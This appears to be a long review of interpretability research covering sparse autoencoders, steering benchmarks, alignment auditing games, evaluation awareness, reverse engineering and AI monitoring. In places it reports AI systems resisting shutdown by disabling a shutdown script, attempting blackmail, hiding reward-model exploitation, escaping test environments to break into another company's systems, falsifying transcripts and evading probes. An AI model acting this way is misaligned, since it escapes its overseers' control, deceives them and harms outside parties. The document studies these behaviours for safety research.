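*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection. The researchers sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

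For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the user's instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
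| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

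Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from the labels on their latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

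Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on poor labels. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent predicted each tag, based on the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active. After dropping rare tags, and latents that had little direct effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

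This is good evidence that some latents cause what their labels describe. SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept. But its overall score is not directly comparable with LoRA's, which came from Wu and colleagues' concepts. Wu and colleagues tested whether a method could steer towards a concept chosen in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that latents matched best. Prompting also scored higher on these new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and see its main use in research, as a check on labels.

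### Searching for unknown concepts

In all of these comparisons, the researchers scored methods on concepts they could already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs have less to offer for such concepts. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and a classifier can learn the relevant direction directly from labelled examples. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to label, but an SAE gives them a long list of candidate concepts to search.

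They cite a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and used a language model to label them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model for hypotheses directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

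The latents didn't have to be reliable for this to work, because once researchers have a label such as "protests or actions of dissent", they can mark the headlines that fit it and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a bad detector, but researchers could still use it to come up with a hypothesis worth testing.

This distinction explains many of the results, though simple methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that helped separate human from AI-written text, because the AI texts in their dataset more often ended in a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion by running their logistic regression on ordinary text and looking at the tokens that activated it most. An SAE, however, can separate several such patterns that a single classifier blends together. The headline study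 also shows that SAEs can reveal patterns in text, and these are easier to verify than claims about how a model works.

A dictionary can also represent only the concepts it has learned. This is a serious limitation in an audit, where the concept that matters may be rare in ordinary text.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and an auditor tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a game that Marks and colleagues created with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's training text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers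 and to conceal this. To win, an auditor must find the motive that connects these behaviours, not just list them.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won this game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%.

How much the SAEs helped depended on their training data. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such a tool would be much less useful if the relevant documents were very rare, or if a motive arose from many documents that never stated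 it.

They repeated the game with NLAs, which translate activations into words. This time, they trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. (The agents and the underlying model differed from those in the earlier study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

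In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the response. Some of these descriptions included the idea that the behaviour was an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

NLAs can evidently help with discovery where an SAE's dictionary falls short, but the researchers had some advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer covered individual biases but never reward models. The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study, and some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge rather than from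 the activation. An auditor at the company that built a model could also start from a copy.

The scoring may have helped too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

The NLA's usefulness also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the pretraining text, they often looked up "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mainly there. In that case, the NLA helped. It helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found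 in any setting.

That suits an NLA's strengths. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA descriptions were right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Such errors matter less in a game where the goal is to find one broad theme than in an investigation that depends on exact details.

One artificial model is a narrow basis for judging any tool. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. In tests on this set, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The Haiku model learned its motive partly from synthetic documents, so agents may find it harder to audit a model that was not trained on descriptions of its flaw.

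### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of tests

Researchers have also used interpretability to question a favourable result for a commercial model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured misalignment had fallen to 0%. But a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

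Such a vector needs no learned dictionary. For the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made one from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined nine alignment tests from that audit. On six, the model showed almost no sign of awareness even before subtraction. On the other three, subtracting the vector more strongly steadily reduced both the model's statements about being tested and the signs of awareness in NLA descriptions. This supports the idea that the vectors affect awareness of testing, at least in Opus 4.6.

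The Sonnet result shows that the 0% score depended partly on something in the model that the vector removed. The J-lens experiment on the blackmail scenario gives similar evidence, since Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations.

Neither experiment shows how often the model would misbehave in real use. Subtracting a vector may weaken general caution along with awareness of testing, which would make the edited model behave worse than an unedited model that was unaware of being tested. The subtraction may also leave some awareness in place, which would make 8% too low. Large edits can disrupt a model whatever their direction, so only an increase in misbehaviour beyond that caused by unrelated vectors of the same size is evidence about the effect of awareness. The safest conclusion is that the original test could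 not establish that the model behaves well in situations it believes are real.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The successes and failures cannot be fully distinguished by whether the concept was known in advance. Anthropic already knew it wanted to study evaluation awareness, and steering was still useful. Subtracting one set of activations from another was enough, so success did not require an elaborate tool.

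A more important difference is whether a simpler method was available. In the probing studies, researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect, so they could train a classifier on the original activations and avoid reconstruction error. In AxBench, they could ask the model to mention a concept. Asking Sonnet 4.5 to behave as though it were not being tested would not have worked in the same way, because the request itself would have suggested a test.

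The successes also produced claims that people could check without trusting the tool. Movva and colleagues could test a hypothesis on headlines, Smith and colleagues could look for question marks in their data, and the researchers in the auditing game knew the answer because they had planted it. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know the answer in advance, so an NLA's account of a hidden motive would still need support from the model's behaviour or training data. If the training data is available and the auditor can guess what to search for, a plain text search may find the cause first.

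## The programme of full reverse engineering

None of the successful audits depended on a complete account of how a model works. Some researchers still want one, because a safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. In a 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues set out what this would take, drawing on the views of researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. Two of those researchers, Jack Lindsey and Neel Nanda, have since announced that their teams are prioritising nearer-term safety work, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

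Reverse engineering, in the review's sense, starts from the network and works out what each part does, whereas probing starts from a concept. This difference matters when a network solves a problem in a way that nobody would have guessed. For example, one small transformer learned to do arithmetic with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock by using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

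### Three steps and their open problems

The review's three steps, decomposition, description and validation, form a cycle. If a test fails, researchers revise the description or divide the network differently.

Much of the review's criticism of the first step concerns faults of SAEs and their relatives, such as high reconstruction error. The review also raises a problem that better training may not fix. A dictionary treats an activation as a collection of separate directions, but the relative positions of features seem to carry meaning too. A list of features, however accurate, won't explain a network's behaviour if that behaviour depends on how all the features are arranged, though it might come close to explaining it if only the relations between nearby features matter.

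For the second step, a good description of a part covers both what activates it and what it then causes. Each is hard to establish. When people looked at the examples that most strongly activated a direction in BERT, an older language model, they gave the direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Gradients can estimate a part's effects with little computation, but they measure the effect of a tiny change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the part. Removing it can push the model into states it never normally enters.

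Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often skipped the third step and treated hypotheses as conclusions. Different teams have published different explanations of the same behaviour. One demanding test is to use the explanation to build a replacement part by hand, then see whether the network still works with it, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve-detecting neurons in an image model. Another is to write a known program into a network's weights and check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

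A circuit that passes its tests may explain less than it seems to. Researchers usually pick a task, find the parts of the model that matter for it, and check that those parts reproduce the model's average performance. Miller and colleagues found that such a circuit can match this average well but still differ greatly from the model on individual prompts. Researchers also chose these tasks because they are simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

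### What counts as a feature

Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, although the main purpose of the first step is to find features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) approach the problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* by asking what a later layer could use.

The usual standard is that some direction separates the inputs that have a property from those that lack it. The gap can be tiny, however. If the reading is 0.501 when the property is present and 0.500 when it is absent, the next layer may be unable to combine it with anything else. Hänni and colleagues therefore require a reading direction r for which

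|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

on every input x. Here a(x) is the activation, and f(x) is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. With ε = 0.1, the reading is always within 0.1 of the right answer, and a later layer can reliably combine two such features.

This definition covers what a network could use, which may differ from what it does use. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents, by this definition, whether any two of its inputs are active together, but no later part of such a network has learned to use that information.

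### Computing in superposition

Most work on superposition concerns how a network stores features. But a network also has to compute new features from old ones, and it may have too few neurons to give each new feature its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons.

The simplest example is the logical operation AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it:

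ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1. A later layer detects whether A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons that receive both. Suppose there are ten of these, one of which also receives C. If only A and B are active, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are active, the neuron that receives C outputs 1 and the other nine output 0, so the average is 0.1.

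| Active inputs | Nine neurons | Neuron that also receives C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

The average is never far from the right answer, and the same neurons can serve many other pairs. This works only if few inputs are active at once, since each additional active input adds interference. For m inputs, the proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, which is far smaller than the number of pairs when m is large enough. But for a thousand inputs and ε = 0.1, it is probably more than one neuron per pair, so the result is more useful as evidence that such sharing is possible than as a guide to real layer sizes. The number of neurons also grows faster when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

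Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how many features a layer can compute from the number of bits needed to specify them. Suppose a layer must compute 10,000 particular ANDs, in a given order, out of the 499,500 possible pairs. Specifying each pair takes about 19 bits, so the weights must encode roughly 189,000 bits in total. At 8 bits per weight, that requires about 23,600 weights, and a layer with one square weight matrix needs at least 154 neurons. In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. The limit does not apply to a layer that computes every possible pair, because its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

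A layer's limit on storing features is much higher than its limit on computing them, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. The limit on computation is good news for reverse engineering because it suggests that a layer computes far fewer features than it could store. But Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results, which cover simple logic with few active inputs, leave out much of what modern models do.

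It is less clear whether ordinary training produces such layers. Braun and colleagues tested weight decomposition on what seemed to be an example, a network trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that this network did better than one computing only 50 of the functions because noise mixed different inputs into its training targets, and that the advantage disappeared without the noise.

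A month later, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reported a more convincing case. Its network is trained to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises one large error much more than many small ones. Each feature has its own pattern of neurons, which the output weights decode. Adler and Shavit report that one of their constructions, in which each output has its own set of neurons and the sets overlap, later appeared in small trained networks. All of this evidence comes from toy models. If language models compute in the same way, labels for single neurons can't fully explain them.

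### Agents as researchers

Even the small circuits in weight-sparse models were slow to explain by hand, so a complete account of a large model would need extensive automation. AI agents now attempt whole research projects as well as describing single neurons. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which a person supplies a topic and agents propose hypotheses, run experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, and check the results.

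In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude Opus 4.1 agent on six circuits that people had already explained. They told the agent which attention heads and MLPs belonged to each circuit and asked what each component did. It wrote its own prompts, swapped activations between them and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were often close to the published ones, but the same model did about as well when they gave it a fixed set of results to interpret in one go.

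Part of the reason may be memory. In the best-known of these tasks, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude could list the heads in this circuit and their roles without running anything, but never mentioned during the analysis that it could recall them. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of recall. Haklay and colleagues then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply once scrambled data exceeded 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Smaller amounts made little difference, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still interpret the results despite the noise.

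The published answers can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. A disagreement between an agent and an expert therefore doesn't by itself show who is mistaken.

They propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts' on all five tasks tested. The test can't detect errors in how an agent describes heads that it has grouped correctly.

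In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten newer agents a simpler job. For each of 20 concepts, the agent wrote test sentences, measured which of 131,072 latents in Gemma 2 9B they activated, and submitted the latent it judged best. At distinguishing the concept from similar text, the top agent scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. The steering comparison is rather unfair to the agents, because they couldn't try steering before they submitted, while some of the experts' latents came from public steering presets.

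The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are more worrying. When looking for a Portuguese latent, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible test sentences but chose a latent that was more active on the English one (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). When looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose one that reached 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible. Agents can catch this kind of error, though not reliably. Opus 5 rejected a supposed latent for cats after finding that "Copycat killer" activated it more strongly than real sentences about cats did.

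Such errors are easy to miss when people read only the final report and it is fluent. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found that research agents often claim positive results on weak evidence. In that study, a second agent checked their work by running the code, and it agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. Such a checker should help with mistakes like GLM-5.2's, though less so if it shares the first agent's assumptions. Checking agents may also lean towards a neutral or positive verdict when the evidence is unclear, according to the paper.

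Better tools have not solved the problem so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Stronger models will probably misread fewer measurements, but they may also remember more published circuits. Sharkey and colleagues had the more basic reservation that even fully automating the methods available in 2025 would not produce satisfactory explanations.

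### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt.

Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the overall impression can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either well-meaning or scheming.

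He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. If researchers know why an alignment method works, they have a better chance of recognising which changes would defeat it, including changes nobody has tried. In a small example of this, researchers used OpenAI's bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes on long lists.

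Researchers need a way to measure progress toward such a distant goal. Gao suggests two measures. One is a simulation test like the one Tigges and colleagues later used on neurons. The other is whether a model still performs well under causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions that Gao and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker versions and tighten them over time.

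As evidence of progress, Gao points to the size of circuits. The 2022 explanation of the "Mary and John" behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. Circuits in the weight-sparse models explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the older circuit comes from an ordinary model, while OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, and that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. His next target is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. He hopes it would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

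### Whether a short explanation exists

One commenter on Gao's essay objects that the world is very detailed, that AI models absorb much of the detail, and that no person could hold it all in mind. Adler and Shavit's counting argument supports this objection for the arbitrary facts a model has learned. Nobody can summarise 10,000 unrelated pairs in much less than 189,000 bits, and knowledge of names and dates is largely arbitrary in this way. However, an explanation of how a model looks up facts doesn't have to list them.

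The commenter anticipates the reply that people could consider only the details they need for a given question. To be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it. Weaker arguments also face difficulties, because some parts of a network compensate when others fail, and some attention heads push against the answer the model eventually gives.

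*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows that full reverse engineering is difficult even for very small networks. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC defines an explanation as a calculation of a network's accuracy from its weights, without sampling examples. An explanation is complete if the coincidences it relies on or leaves unexplained total no more bits than training put into the weights.

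For a ten-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Its explanation of the network used 14 bits to record the signs and sizes of weights, 4 bits to compare slopes, and 22 bits for two pairs of slopes that match to one part in 2,048. These add up to 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of information that training supplied.

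ARC checked the cases in this network almost one by one, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. It more or less understood a 32-parameter network for lists of three numbers. It did not manage to explain a 432-parameter network for lists of ten, although it worked out the approximate roles of five of the 16 neurons. Judging by the title of a LessWrong reply, at least one reader has since tried. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so the difficulty of explaining these small networks is strong evidence that a complete account of a large language model is a long way off.

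ARC's standard allows an explanation to be as long as the information in the weights, so a model without a short description could still have a complete explanation. No person could read it, but a computer might use it to estimate the chance of a very rare failure. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### What a partial explanation can miss

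Explanations of large models will be partial for the foreseeable future. This is riskiest for the unexpected failures that Gao most wants to anticipate, because they may depend on the part that nobody has explained. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs but none that covers them all. The worry is reasonable, since Miller and colleagues found that circuits fit a model's average behaviour better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

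A third commenter defends the ambitious programme on the grounds that even a partial explanation can be useful if it identifies the cause of a known fault. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Someone who understood where the behaviour came from could correct it at the source, and that kind of understanding might be harder for the model to evade. Nobody has yet shown this in a large model. The commenter thinks existing approaches should be judged by where they could lead after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, which is a reasonable standard only if there is that much time.

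## The case for working on safety tasks first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and particularly values work that could be useful in two to five. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published four days before Gao's essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave up complete reverse engineering as their goal. They urged other researchers to put more effort into problems directly relevant to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

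Nanda and colleagues were partly reacting to slow progress. Dictionaries still had large errors, and backup pathways made ablations hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long written reasoning and many tool calls, while most interpretability methods explain the choice of a single token. They suspect that a network has some legible structure that drives its main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think the field's successes have come from studying the legible structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

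But models had also become more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had theorised that models might behave differently when tested, but had seen only minor signs of this behaviour. They could now study it directly.

The team's experience with SAEs shaped its new approach. For the first half of 2024, it mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said he had learned little in those months. The team learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison of SAEs with simple probes.

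### Choosing a task before a method

A project of this kind starts with a goal that would help make AGI safe, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers can't yet test anything on the future models they care about, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem that they can attempt on current models. Success at a good proxy task should convince them that they have moved closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give several examples:

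| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models |
|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress a behaviour that depends on awareness of testing |
| Find hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Detect deception | Catch a model lying in a natural setting, such as when asked whether it faked test results |
| Control what fine-tuning teaches | Stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data |

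A proxy task can be as simple as testing a prediction. Researchers who think they know why a model misbehaves can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try that change.

Researchers should begin with the easiest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. If these fail, they can try more complicated ones and use the simple methods as baselines. Nanda and colleagues say they would still welcome a complex technique from reverse engineering if it demonstrably worked on an important task.

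The researchers needed only the easiest methods for one of their own investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a message that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When the researchers added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

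The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. For Gemini, however, the researchers had made a prediction that could have failed, without examining any activations. Nanda and colleagues no longer think that evidence from inside a model is inherently more rigorous.

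Their programme is therefore broader than mechanistic interpretability. It includes steering a model without explaining it, and explaining a model without using its internals.

### Exploration with a time limit

Nanda and colleagues also leave room for research that starts from curiosity. They recommend choosing a setting where discoveries are likely to matter, exploring freely for a fixed period (they aim for two weeks), and then looking for a proxy task to check the findings. Researchers who find no such task can extend the period once, but should then move on.

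One project the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, with the base model it came from. The researchers compared the two models' predictions at each token and found that the large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. When the base model was made to continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. This suggested that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

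The team's recommended topics include reasoning models, real cases of deception or cheating, and whether models have anything like goals and beliefs. It also wants monitors for harmful behaviour that take little compute, AI agents that can carry out investigations, and better ways to tell a malicious act from a confused one. It leaves out toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models, and projects on them need a more convincing link to safety. This standard is demanding for much of the work on SAEs, transcoders and weight decomposition, which researchers tested mainly on small models.

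Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey, whose team is at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research. His team's experiment on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests began when they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Choosing steering vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced would have spoiled the experiment, since a vector could cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to whether the model thought it was being tested. Nanda and colleagues think this approach works for Lindsey's team because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is usually something interesting to find. They don't expect most researchers to have the same advantages.

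### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into readable components and describe how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. As evidence that it is, Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The day before his announcement, the *Technical primer* (2026)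 from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Anthropic also has real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it.

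The team has three main lines of work:

- **Monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.** White-box monitoring inspects activations as well as text. Methods that translate activations into words already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production.
- **Finding the causes of bad behaviour.** Researchers change the context, generate new responses from the same point, examine activations and look for the parts of the network responsible. AI agents have had some early success in finding such parts.
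- **Basic science of cognition and generalisation.** This includes how models represent and use concepts, and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. The J-lens research is an example.

Lindsey acknowledges that white-box methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now, they can flag problems that text monitors would miss.

OpenAI gives activations a similar supporting role. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes on activations, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Probes suit the first stage because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they can run constantly with little extra computation. A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if later stages filter them out, but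 those stages can't correct a miss if they examine only what the probe flagged.

An incident in July 2026 shows why investigators might want evidence from activations. AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report or OpenAI's. OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's researchers could no longer run the main model involved.

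Activations would have given the investigators evidence beyond what the agents wrote. But OpenAI said that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the monitor had been running. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for running existing monitors than for white-box monitoring.

### Doubts about finding deception

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a more ambitious target, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That date has not yet passed, but Lindsey's admission suggests that much remains to be done.

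In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda criticises an argument for relying on interpretability that he used to find convincing: a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. He calls this "an isolated demand for rigor", because people who make the argument focus on the flaws of methods that study behaviour while assuming that interpretability will have no serious flaws of its own.

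Nanda hopes that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but he thinks a failure to find any "tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The missing and unreliable latents in SAE dictionaries support his doubt.

An unreliable detector can still add protection if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 10 of every 100 harmful acts, and a probe misses half. Together they miss only five if their misses are independent, but all ten if the probe catches only acts that the text monitor also catches. The overlap in their misses therefore matters as much as the probe's accuracy. That overlap may also change if a model learns to evade the probe. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

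Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole bottom-up approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that complex systems can rarely be explained from their smallest parts up, and that a very large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start with patterns across many neurons and work down only as needed. One critic, commenting on the DeepMind post, called the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable".

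ARC's struggle to explain a network with 432 parameters supports the doubts about complete explanations. The argument is weaker against partial ones. OpenAI's explanation of a bracket circuit, for example, started from individual neurons and still yielded correct predictions. But steering and probing, which are top-down methods, have produced some of the most useful results so far.

### How much time there is

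Research that might take decades is harder to justify if AI could become dangerous sooner. In his 2025 essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that there might not be that much time. Some experts now expect much less. According to Henry, Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, spoke in a November 2026 lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and added that this estimate did not come from a model that produces precise numbers.

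Yet ARC itself pursues one of the most demanding forms of reverse engineering. Someone can expect danger soon and still favour ambitious research if they doubt that simpler methods will work on the most capable models. Choosing between the approaches therefore requires some view of how likely each is to succeed in the time left, as well as how much time that is.

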